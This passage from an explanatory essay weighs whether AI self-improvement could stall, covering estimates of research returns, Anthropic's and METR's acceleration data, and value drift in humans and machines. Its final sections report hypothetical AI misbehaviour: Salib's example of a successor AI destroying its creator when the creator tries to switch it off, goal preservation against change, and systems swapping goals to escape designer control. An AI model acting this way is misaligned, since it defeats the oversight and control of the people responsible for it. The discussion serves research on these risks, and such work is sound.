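This is below 1 when $r$ is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| $r$ | Days for the next four doublings | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74, 100 | Slowing |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Accelerating |

Improvement never stops in the slowing case of this model, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but another always follows. Software improves without limit for any $r$ above zero, and $r$ only determines how quickly. An estimate below 1 would therefore be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't be evidence that the depth of self-improvement is fixed.

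### Estimates of r

The research group Epoch has estimated $r$ in several fields by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collect the central estimates.

| Field | $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Even that range is probably too narrow, because Epoch measured research effort by counting people who published papers, and it measured the compute needed to train a system but not to run it.

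Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of $r$ to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power and the researchers in their scenario would not. This range is the best available estimate of $r$, and it includes values both below and above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion without growth in computing power at 30% to 60%.

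Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found signs of falling returns in more recent data. Their work, summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since ideas also get harder to find in the accelerating version of the example above. To prevent an explosion, the cost of finding new ideas would have to rise faster than the workforce that those ideas make possible.

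### How far software could improve

On fixed hardware, $r$ cannot stay above zero forever. Eth and Davidson expect $r$ to fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware can run, but they see no reason for this limit to lie just above human level.

Eth and Davidson compare AI training with human learning. A brain performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a person takes about $10^9$ seconds, or 30 years, to become a productive adult, which comes to about $10^{24}$ operations. The largest AI training runs already used close to $10^{26}$ operations at the time they wrote, so a learning method as efficient as the brain's could have cut the computation by a factor of about 100. They expected even more room for improvement in the first systems able to automate all AI research.

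Nobody knows how far software could improve beyond the brain. A later study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, based its estimate on interviewees' guesses about the possible gains. In a comment on LessWrong, one of its authors called the estimate especially speculative and accepted that the range should be much wider.

This uncertainty affects the number of doublings less than the total improvement. A hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, and a trillionfold improvement is only about 40. If an estimate of the total improvement is wrong by a factor of a million, the number of doublings is off by about 20.

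### Experiments and training time

AI research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. Past gains in software may have come partly from growth in computing power, which let researchers test methods at new scales. On fixed hardware, a lineage of self-improving systems would soon use up the easy discoveries at the scales that hardware could support. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that, because of diminishing returns, faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money.

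Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Many capable AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, the computing power they need may grow as fast as better software reduces it. Eth and Davidson regard this as an open question.

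Training takes time as well. If every new model takes two months to train, a lineage can go through only six rounds a year, however capable its models are. This limits the pace of improvement but not the total number of rounds. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. But to shorten its runs, the lineage has to use some of its efficiency gains for speed instead of ability.

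### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help build their successors, but he denies that the process will keep amplifying itself and gives three reasons.

He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error on a test, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and no single score measures that.

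Adding more agents also brings less and less. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about work that only partly divides among many processors. If a share $p$ of the work divides among $s$ agents and the rest doesn't, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents finish about five times as fast as one, and a hundred finish about nine times as fast. No number of agents can finish more than ten times as fast. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas, so the real gain may be smaller.

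Lambert's third source of friction is political. Large experiments are expensive, and people will keep arguing over who gets the chips. He thinks this matters less than the other two sources, but that better AI won't remove it.

The losses he describes would change the speed of a lineage more than its depth. In Eth and Davidson's model, software keeps improving at a constant rate, without limit, even when $r$ is 0.5, the bottom of their range for fixed hardware. Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only while the undivided share of the work stays the same. The ceiling would rise if a better model could take over some of the decisions that people make now, or get the same answer from fewer experiments.

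### What Anthropic's data measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from the company's research institute, gives figures from inside an AI developer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much per day as in 2024 |
| Staff estimates of their own output | 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI (median of 130 people) |
| Speeding up the training code for a small model | About 3 times as fast with Claude in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
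| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| An open problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97% of the gap to the best possible score, two researchers 23% |

Most of these figures describe how much AI helps with work that people have chosen. Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. It expects that staff overestimated their own gains too. It deliberately picked 129 moments when the human researcher had taken a detour for the comparison of research steps, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. In the safety project, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

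The training-code test comes closest to measuring whether later models are better at improving AI software. Every model starts from the same code, which a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make four times as fast. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is therefore a large increase in ability. But the test doesn't measure how much harder improvement becomes, because its starting code never gets better, whereas a real lineage has to improve on its own latest version.

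METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's overall progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check.

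Some readers objected that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports. Both findings can be correct, because growing compute may account for much of each year's progress while AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

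The acceleration also doesn't establish that $r$ is above 1. When AI first takes over a large part of the research, the amount of research jumps, and progress speeds up whatever the value of $r$. The pace after the jump is the better test, because if returns are low, it will drift back down unless people keep adding chips and staff. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the study.

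### Forecasts in late 2026

If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 models failed at four-digit addition, and in 2026 they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in 88 hours. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

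Patel thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because it rewards persistence and the combination of known ideas, and because a developer can measure whether a new method works. Critics answered that choosing the measurement is the hard part. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measurements that don't depend on one approach to AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. These are good for judging a finished model but help less in deciding which of a thousand ideas to test in an expensive training run.

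Informed people still disagree widely about how likely software alone is to set off an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%. He meant a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on roughly fixed chips and data, compressing about ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is earlier than it used to be, since a section of Patel's previous interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

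Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% is conditional on AI having already automated all AI research, while Erdil's estimate also includes the chance that this won't happen in time, so their figure isn't directly comparable with these numbers. None of the forecasts is an estimate of depth. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 can still believe that self-improvement will continue for centuries afterward.

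### When falling returns point to the seed

Suppose progress at an AI company slowed sharply next year, even with plenty of chips and electricity. The remaining improvements might be hard for any researcher to find, as in Hanson's argument for a plateau, and then every lineage would slow down at about the same point. Or the way the company's models learn might keep them from finding improvements that another kind of system would find. Only in the second case would the seed's design have limited the lineage.

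Anthropic considers a limit of this kind in its scenario for a stall. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and getting it might take a new architecture to replace the Transformer, the basic design of all current frontier models. Lambert similarly expects AI to get very good at improving a given score without producing the new paradigms the field needs. If they are right, successive generations of Transformers would level off at a point where systems with a different initial design, running on the same chips, would have kept improving.

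A line of models limited by its architecture could still get past that limit if one of the models invented a replacement. Patel reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier than they did, because attention, its central idea, was already in use. Current models are good at combining known ideas. But it is easier to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together, so this one example doesn't show that a model could pick the right combination in advance.

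The brain's efficiency is better evidence that a different design could get further with the same computing power. Even so, the way the models learn would fix the depth of self-improvement only if none of their successors could discover a better way to learn.

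## Value drift as a limit on human intelligence

The human brain is efficient, yet a few people are far more intelligent than the rest of us. Why didn't natural selection make everyone that intelligent, or go further? bhauth's answer is that a human mind partly builds itself during childhood. A mind that did more of this would become more capable but also drift further from the aims that selection favoured, such as having children. Selection would therefore stop extending the process.

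This would limit how far one mind can rebuild itself as it grows up, but not how many successors a lineage can produce. It is still bhauth's main reason for thinking that value drift can stop self-improvement.

### Why human childhood is so long

*ai self improvement is possible* starts from the claim that humans take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal. Greenland sharks take longer, more than a century, but human childhood is still very long for a mammal. Horses grow larger than people and reach full size sooner, so body growth can't be the reason. A long childhood is also a serious evolutionary disadvantage, so bhauth concludes that the brain must need the time.

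Human children learn even basic actions like walking more slowly than other young animals, possibly because the human brain is a deeper network, with more layers of processing between input and output. But extra layers would delay every response, and human reaction times are similar to those of other animals our size.

Humans might instead have better settings for the same learning process, such as a better basic architecture or a better rate of learning from each experience. bhauth replies that artificial networks that end up performing better also tend to do better early in training. Similarly, very intelligent adults were usually ahead of their classmates as children. If humans were just apes with better settings, human babies should be ahead of baby chimpanzees, but they start out behind.

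In bhauth's view, that leaves self-improvement. Most animals learn by trial and error, guided by reward, while humans also use one part of the mind to build or adjust another. Someone learning a new game might begin by pretending to play a familiar one. bhauth thinks the brain then copies the system it uses for the old game and retrains the copy. People can also decide how much to learn from an event, for example by telling themselves it was rare bad luck. Building a mind in stages would take longer at first but let it develop further.

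This argument works by elimination but leaves out some plausible alternatives. An artificial network set to change less after each example often learns more slowly but ends up more accurate, so settings can produce a slow start and a strong finish. Children may also need a long time because they have so much to learn from other people, including a language. Ordinary learning could fill those years without any part of the mind redesigning another.

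Some genetic evidence fits bhauth's account. If early mental systems build later ones, small inherited differences should matter more as a child grows. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko et al., 2026) compared the IQs of 6,495 British children at ages 4, 8 and 16 with a score that adds up the small effects of thousands of common genetic variants. The score predicted IQ better as the children got older, especially in the upper half of the IQ range. But this could also happen if children who find reading easy read more.

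### Hunger and other monitoring systems

bhauth's other argument concerns simple mental systems that can overrule more capable ones. In *ai self improvement is possible*, a woman called Alice is trying to lose weight, but she eats a box of cakes when somebody puts it in front of her. Hunger has overridden her plan. It is short-sighted, since it takes over only when food is within reach, but it also draws on her more advanced knowledge, because she won't try to eat food that she knows is plastic.

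People sometimes try to get around these systems. Smokers try to trick themselves into smoking less. A student who would rather call a girl he likes than do his homework tells himself that good grades will make her more likely to date him, but he doesn't really believe it and still can't concentrate.

If such systems exist to keep behaviour close to what evolution favoured, they are useful only if they drift less than the systems they monitor. bhauth suggests that the monitors might be almost entirely innate, with only slight adjustment through experience, or that the mind might develop as a chain of systems, each building the next, with the monitors near the beginning. bhauth prefers the second explanation because the monitors seem too adaptable to be innate, and because drugs such as heroin can change them in lasting ways. If the simpler systems did build the more capable ones, a mind can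 improve itself from below human level.

But being able to overrule a system is not evidence of having built it. A fire alarm can empty an office building it had no part in designing. Hunger could also be innate and still respond to what a person has learned about plastic food. The examples show that people have conflicting motives and that the more sophisticated ones don't always win, but many accounts of how the mind develops are consistent with this.

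### How selection would impose the limit

bhauth thinks human values drift much more than those of animals. Instead of just having children, intelligent people make model trains, write complex open-source games, or build LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. The drift hypothesis is that more self-modification would make people more capable but that the loss from their changed aims would outweigh the gain.

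In the following invented example, genes influence how much a mind modifies itself.

| Self-modification | Children a person could raise with full effort | Share of effort spent on children | Children raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Medium | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| High | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |

Selection favours the medium level. People at the high level are the most capable, and nothing in their minds prevented them from reaching it, but they raise fewer children and so become less common in later generations.

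So this limit comes from natural selection, not from any resistance in the mind itself. People often choose experiences they expect to change their values, as bhauth points out. Hunger and similar systems can block a particular action, but they don't stop a person from learning. The limit works only over generations, so one person can go well past it. It would also move if circumstances changed. For example, if grandparents raised most children, the high level might become the best one for reproduction.

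Model trains and observatories are weak evidence for this account, because evolution produced the human brain long before either existed. Drift could have set the limit only if it led hunter-gatherers to raise fewer children. An unusually clever hunter-gatherer might have neglected her family to study the stars, but she might also have found more food, and bhauth offers no evidence about which effect was larger.

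People can also have fewer children without any drift in their values. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) uses contraception as an example of how human goals differ from what would maximize reproduction. Someone who wants sex and affection may have the same desires as her ancestors, but contraception now lets her satisfy them without having a baby.

### Mutational load

bhauth considers a rival explanation, mutational load, which is the burden of harmful mutations that every population carries. New mutations appear in each generation, and selection takes time to remove them. If high intelligence requires a very precise set of genes, only a few people will have that set by chance.

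bhauth rejects this because intelligent people have such different minds. Some people can't picture three-dimensional objects or remember faces, and others have synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers another. The most intelligent people vary in such ways too, instead of converging on a single type. bhauth mentions the reply that precision might matter at some lower level beneath all this variety, but says only that this doesn't seem correct.

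Intelligent people could have many kinds of mind and still all have few harmful mutations, just as a sports car and a lorry have very different designs but both run badly with a faulty fuel pump. The review *Genetics and intelligence differences* suggests something close to this, that many different mutations can disrupt normal development but high intelligence "requires that everything works right".

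Genetic studies support part of this idea. Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015), in *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, compared 1,409 people whose estimated IQ averaged 176 with 3,253 people from the general population. No single variant reliably distinguished the groups. But rare variants that alter proteins were linked to high intelligence less often than chance would predict, which suggests that they usually do more harm than good.

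Larger studies have since identified some of the genes involved. In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) studied rare damaging variants in about 438,000 British adults, estimating test scores for those who hadn't taken the test. They found 26 genes in which such variants were associated with intelligence, always with lower scores. The effects ranged from about a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one, or roughly 4 to 15 IQ points. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* also links a higher total number of damaging variants to less education, slower reactions and weaker reasoning. An earlier, much smaller study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no such link.

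Mutational load reduces intelligence, but it seems to explain little of the difference between most people. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA account for about 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, so a person whose rare variants are one standard deviation better than average would score only about 1.5 IQ points higher.

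Their results also suggest that load matters less for very intelligent people. At age 4, variants that disable a gene were associated with an IQ loss almost four times as large near the bottom of the range as near the top. By 16 this difference had disappeared, mainly because the loss at the bottom had shrunk. Malawsky and colleagues suggest that the brain may compensate for some faults as it develops, or that some affected children recover from early health problems. If high intelligence required a nearly perfect set of genes, we would expect the damage to be greatest at the top and to last.

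But the 1% figure leaves out rare variants in the rest of the genome. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, which covers 34 traits and diseases, attributes about 20% of heritability to rare variants of all kinds. If intelligence is typical of these traits and about half of its variation is genetic, rare variants would account for about a tenth of the differences between people. We also can't infer from variation how much load lowers the average. If everybody carried the same hundred harmful mutations, those mutations would explain none of the differences between people, even if they made everyone less intelligent.

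Common variants offer a simpler explanation of why intelligent people differ so much. Van den Berg and colleagues found 620 independent signals among common variants after adding data from other studies. Suppose each signal has a favourable version with an equal effect and a frequency of one half. Everyone has two copies of each, so an average person has 620 favourable copies out of 1,240, with a standard deviation of about 18. Someone four standard deviations above average has only about 690, so two such people could have quite different sets.

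On these assumptions, even the most intelligent people are far from having every favourable variant, so bhauth is probably right that a need for rare genetic precision isn't the main limit on human intelligence. But value drift isn't the only other possible explanation, because selection for intelligence could have stopped for reasons unrelated to either one.

### Energy, birth and the care of babies

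For any proposed improvement to the human body, Bostrom and Sandberg ask why we haven't already evolved it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and give three kinds of answer. The improvement may have had drawbacks that were too great in the environment where humans evolved, it may serve human values without increasing reproduction, or evolution may have had no way to produce it.

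A more powerful brain had several such drawbacks. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (60% in newborns). A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. The brain could do more of its growing after birth, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that delaying maturity was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now. If 2% of children die each year, five more years of childhood reduce the number who reach adulthood by about 10%. Those extra deaths could stop selection from lengthening childhood even if nobody's values changed.

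A commenter on *ai self improvement is possible* objected that human childhood is slow for biological reasons. In the commenter's view, babies start out behind because their mothers have to give birth early, not because their minds are building themselves. A baby born with more than half of its adult brain size would need another three months in the womb, and the birth would probably kill the mother.

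Early birth explains much of the slow start, including why babies take so long to walk. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* estimates that humans are born about seven months early, based on how much of adult brain size they have reached at birth compared with other great apes. An older estimate was a full year. Neither estimate can explain why growing up takes well over ten years.

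Early birth may also have helped to make humans intelligent. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose a feedback loop. Larger brains require earlier births, earlier births produce more helpless babies, and helpless babies need more intelligent parents, who have larger brains. In their mathematical model, a child who survives birth also survives to adulthood with probability

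$$P = e^{-M\gamma/I},$$

where $M$ is the time from birth to maturity, $I$ is the parents' intelligence and $\gamma$ sets the general level of danger. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the death rate. If 64% of children would otherwise survive, 80% now do.

Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 for 100 generations. Brains grew and births came earlier in a self-reinforcing cycle, but only in populations that started with large enough brains and early enough births. They also found that primates tend to be more intelligent when they wean their young later, and this mostly remained true after accounting for other factors, such as brain size. They present the theory as tentative because the simulation shows only that the cycle is possible.

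If they are right, bhauth may have cause and effect backwards. Humans could have become intelligent because their babies needed so much care, rather than needing a long childhood to become intelligent. Both could be true, however, since a long childhood that began as a burden on parents could later have given children time to learn.

*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that larger brains slow development and reduce the rate of reproduction across vertebrates. Parents can make up for this by feeding and protecting their young for longer. In a preliminary comparison of 18 primate species, the young of species with relatively large brains were more likely to survive to reproductive age, even though they took longer to reach it. The amount of food and care parents can provide may therefore set the limit on brain size.

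### Trade-offs within the mind

More of a mental ability, such as concentration, isn't always better, even if it takes no extra energy. Suppose that $t$ seconds on a task bring a reward of $1-e^{-0.6t}$, so each extra second adds less than the one before, and that switching to a new task takes five seconds. The average reward per second is highest if a person switches after about three seconds. Someone who switches after one second gets 28% less, and someone who stays for ten gets 36% less. Better concentration would help the first person and hurt the second.

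Drug studies have found similar patterns. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. Memory can also be too good. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with an apparently limitless memory who had trouble recognizing faces because he remembered every change of expression.

Trade-offs like these may explain why people don't have perfect concentration or total recall, but they are a less convincing explanation for limits on general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which wouldn't happen if every gain in one ability caused an equal loss in another.

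### Falling birth rates

bhauth also suggests that people may adjust how much they modify themselves in response to their surroundings. In *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, the proposal is that safety and plentiful food lead to a longer childhood and a one-time rise in average intelligence. Values would then drift further, which might show up as lower fertility or more obsession with hobbies. bhauth notes that this resembles some countries today, but raises it only as a hypothesis.

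Researchers don't seem to have tested this idea, and the related evidence is mixed. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which people with higher IQs had fewer children in many modern societies. But in 2019 the demographers Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay found that, among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who did better on the army's intelligence test had more children, and the relationship was stronger in comparisons between brothers.

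Neither result directly tests bhauth's proposal, which is about how the same genes would respond to different surroundings. Intelligence also isn't a measure of self-modification. People may have fewer children because of contraception, longer education or the cost of housing. One part of the proposal already looks doubtful, because puberty now comes earlier in well-fed populations than it did in the nineteenth century. If childhood has become longer, the change has been social or mental rather than physical.

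### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different reason why more intelligence would stop paying off in surviving children.

| Explanation | Why selection stops | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Value drift | More capable people put less effort into raising children | Genes that prolong mental development raise ability but reduce the wish for children |
| Mutational load | New harmful mutations replace those that selection removes | Siblings with fewer harmful mutations are much more intelligent but want just as many children |
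| Energy and birth | Larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous | With ample food and safe caesareans, selection favours larger brains without a change in aims |
| Delayed maturity | More children die before they can reproduce | Genes that prolong childhood reduce survival to adulthood, but not the wish for children |

The best place to look for value drift would be a society without modern contraception or medicine, since conditions there are closer to those in which the limit arose. Researchers would need to record how many children people wanted, how much effort they put into raising them, and how many survived, because a low birth rate alone could result from either drift or a shortage of food.

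They would also need a way to measure how much a mind modifies itself, as distinct from how much it learns, and bhauth doesn't propose one. Until somebody does, drift has less direct support than the other explanations, because the drawbacks of large brains and the harm from mutations can already be measured. Drift could still be one of several drawbacks of greater intelligence. Selection for intelligence stops when the combined drawbacks cancel the benefit, so even a little drift would make it stop somewhat sooner.

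## Value drift as a limit on self-improving machines

According to bhauth, value drift limits how far human minds rebuild themselves because people whose aims have changed too much raise fewer children. Machines don't raise children, so drift would have to stop a lineage of machines in some other way. The drive to improve could fade unnoticed from one generation to the next, most likely in systems that don't look ahead. A system that does look ahead could foresee that its successor would have different aims and refuse to build it.

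### How the drive to improve could fade

The case for fading rests on an argument in another of bhauth's 2023 posts, *self improvement executors are not goal maximizers*. Suppose developers want to cure a disease. They could build a system $S_0$ that looks for cures, a system $S_1$ that builds systems like $S_0$, or a system $S_2$ that builds systems like $S_1$. If agents carry out habits rather than maximize goals, as bhauth holds, the developers have to give $S_2$ the habits that lead it to build a good $S_1$. Those would differ from the habits that find cures, so telling $S_2$ to cure the disease and letting it work out the rest would not be enough.

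bhauth accepts that specifying $S_2$ may sometimes be easier than specifying $S_0$. But success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next.

The post responds to a proposal to design AIs that want to be shut down, as an alarm for dangerous self-improvement. bhauth objects that developers can only train a system to take an available action that happens to shut it down, such as pressing a button. If they remove the button, the system is no more likely to look for a power switch than to do anything else. A drive to improve could be just as narrow. A model that learned to make better models by tuning training code might do nothing when the next gain requires a new kind of chip, even if it could design one.

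This worry seems less serious for language models than for the systems bhauth had in mind. The instruction "make the next model better" stays the same whether the work involves code or chips, and a model that follows instructions well can apply it to different kinds of work. The risk is that some change in training makes the model less responsive to that instruction and nobody checks.

### Small losses over many handovers

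Let $p$ be the probability that a successor keeps its parent's drive to improve. If $p$ is the same at every handover and the outcomes are independent, the expected share of lineages that still have the drive after $n$ handovers is $p^n$.

| Chance of keeping the drive at each handover | Handovers until half of lineages have lost it | Share that still have it after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
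| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

In this model, every lineage eventually loses the drive, but the seed's design doesn't fix how many rounds that takes. Among lineages with identical seeds and a 99% chance of keeping the drive at each handover, about one in ten loses it within ten handovers, and about one in ten still has it after 229.

The model also leaves out anything that could repair the loss. Suppose each parent tests its successor, catches nine out of ten failures and tries again. A 1% risk per handover then falls to about 0.1%, and half the lineages last nearly 700 handovers instead of 69. If the tests also improve with each generation, the total risk can stay small forever, as in Armstrong's chain of probably sound successors.

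Testing whether a model has a drive to improve itself is harder than testing whether it has the ability. A model that fails to improve its training code may be unable to, or may not be trying. The tester's values could also drift along with those of the systems it tests. One safeguard is to keep an unchanged copy of an early system and use it to check later ones, though the early copy might be too weak to understand them.

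### Selection among many successors

A lineage can also survive by branching. Suppose every system that has the drive builds two successors, and each successor keeps the drive with probability 0.9. Let $q$ be the chance that the whole family eventually loses it. For this to happen, both branches must fail, and a branch fails if the successor loses the drive or if its own descendants eventually do. So

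$$q = (0.1 + 0.9q)^2.$$

The smallest solution is $1/81$, so about 1.2% of these families would eventually run out of systems with the drive. Most single lineages with the same odds would lose it within seven handovers. If each system has two successors, a family is certain to lose the drive only if $p$ is one half or less.

Doubling can't continue for long, since 30 rounds would produce over a billion systems, but a lineage can last with far fewer. If there is room for only ten systems, and those that still have the drive build the next ten, the lineage ends only when all ten successors lose the drive in the same round. If each has a 10% risk of losing it, the chance of that is one in ten billion per round. This assumes that the systems fail independently, but ten copies of one model that went through the same training might all lose the drive together.

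Selection can also happen during training, when reinforcement learning makes some dispositions more common and others rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures cause such changes. Researchers could treat the drive to improve as one such disposition and track it from one model to the next. A company that rewards its models for successful AI research seems likely to strengthen that drive.

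### When final goals drift but the drive survives

Instrumental convergence could preserve the drive to self-improve even if nobody tests or selects for it. A lineage's goal might drift from curing diseases to proving theorems, and later to building telescopes. If greater ability helps with each of these goals, every generation has a reason to build a better successor.

Suppose the final goal changes in 10% of handovers from one system to its successor, and 5% of the new goals give a system no reason to improve. The chance of losing the drive to improve is then 0.5% per handover. After 100 handovers, value drift would have changed the goal at some point in all but about one in 38,000 lineages, but about 61% would still have that drive.

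The 5% figure matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it should be. Goals that a system can complete seem the most likely to end a lineage. A system whose goal is to prove one theorem, and which expects to finish next month, has little reason to spend a year building a successor.

bhauth considers it an open question whether self-improving systems would hold on to the aim of creating smarter agents more firmly than the other goals that designers give them. Instrumental convergence suggests that they would, but having a reason to do something isn't the same as doing it. Many smokers have excellent reasons to quit. Convergence sustains the drive only in systems that notice what would serve their goals and act on it. Since better improvers are probably better at this too, the chance of keeping the drive could rise as the lineage develops.

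### Goal preservation

The same thesis also gives a system a reason to stop improving itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) trace the reasoning to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that any intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. A system whose goal is to cure diseases can expect fewer cures if its later versions have a different goal, so it should avoid changes that would alter its goals.

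This depends on the system judging the future by its present goals. If it instead judges the future by how fully its later self will achieve whatever goals it then has, it has a reason to switch to an easy goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that intelligent systems might escape their designers' control this way. Such a switch could also end the chain of successors, because a system that can achieve its new goal by doing nothing has no reason to build a better version of itself.

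Goal preservation conflicts with self-improvement whenever becoming more capable risks changing one's goals.

### Why an AI might fear its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, bases a prediction on this conflict in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. He uses "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it has feelings. Salib circulated an earlier version of the paper in May 2023, a month before bhauth asked whether self-improvement has a fixed depth.

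In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel. The new AI starts to take apart the hardware its creator runs on. When the creator tries to switch off the new AI, it destroys the creator.

The first AI might try to avoid this by giving its successor a copy of its own objective. But developers usually reward a system for what it does itself. If the objective is to make as many paper clips as possible, and each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes, the two will compete for metal. Exact copies of the first AI would compete too, because each would aim to make the clips itself.

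Even a shared objective may not be enough, because a system can learn to value something other than what training rewarded, a problem called goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key it collected could earn a reward. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

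Salib imagines a paper-clip AI that has learned in this way to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting clips in a mould is faster. The successor does better on that objective, but the first AI values only bending, so by its own values the project has failed. It also can't write those values into the successor directly, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

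The example shows how aims could drift even when every system in the lineage trains on the same objective, but not how much they would drift. Bending and casting may diverge quickly, but a successor that starts from its parent's weights and trains a little more might keep most of its parent's values.

The economist Joshua Gans had already used formal economic models to study whether AIs would have incentives to improve themselves. According to Salib, Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve the problem of aligning them. Salib thinks both assumptions are disputable and tries to do without them.

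### Three abilities and the order they arrive in

Salib argues that whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see that an improved system could threaten its goals, and to align an improved system with those goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Sees the risk, can improve itself, can align | Waits until it can align its successor |
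| Sees the risk, can align, can improve itself | Waits until it can improve itself |
| Can improve itself, sees the risk, can align | Starts improving, then pauses until it can align |
| Can improve itself, can align, sees the risk | Improves without a pause |
| Can align, sees the risk, can improve itself | Improves as soon as it can |
| Can align, can improve itself, sees the risk | Improves as soon as it can |

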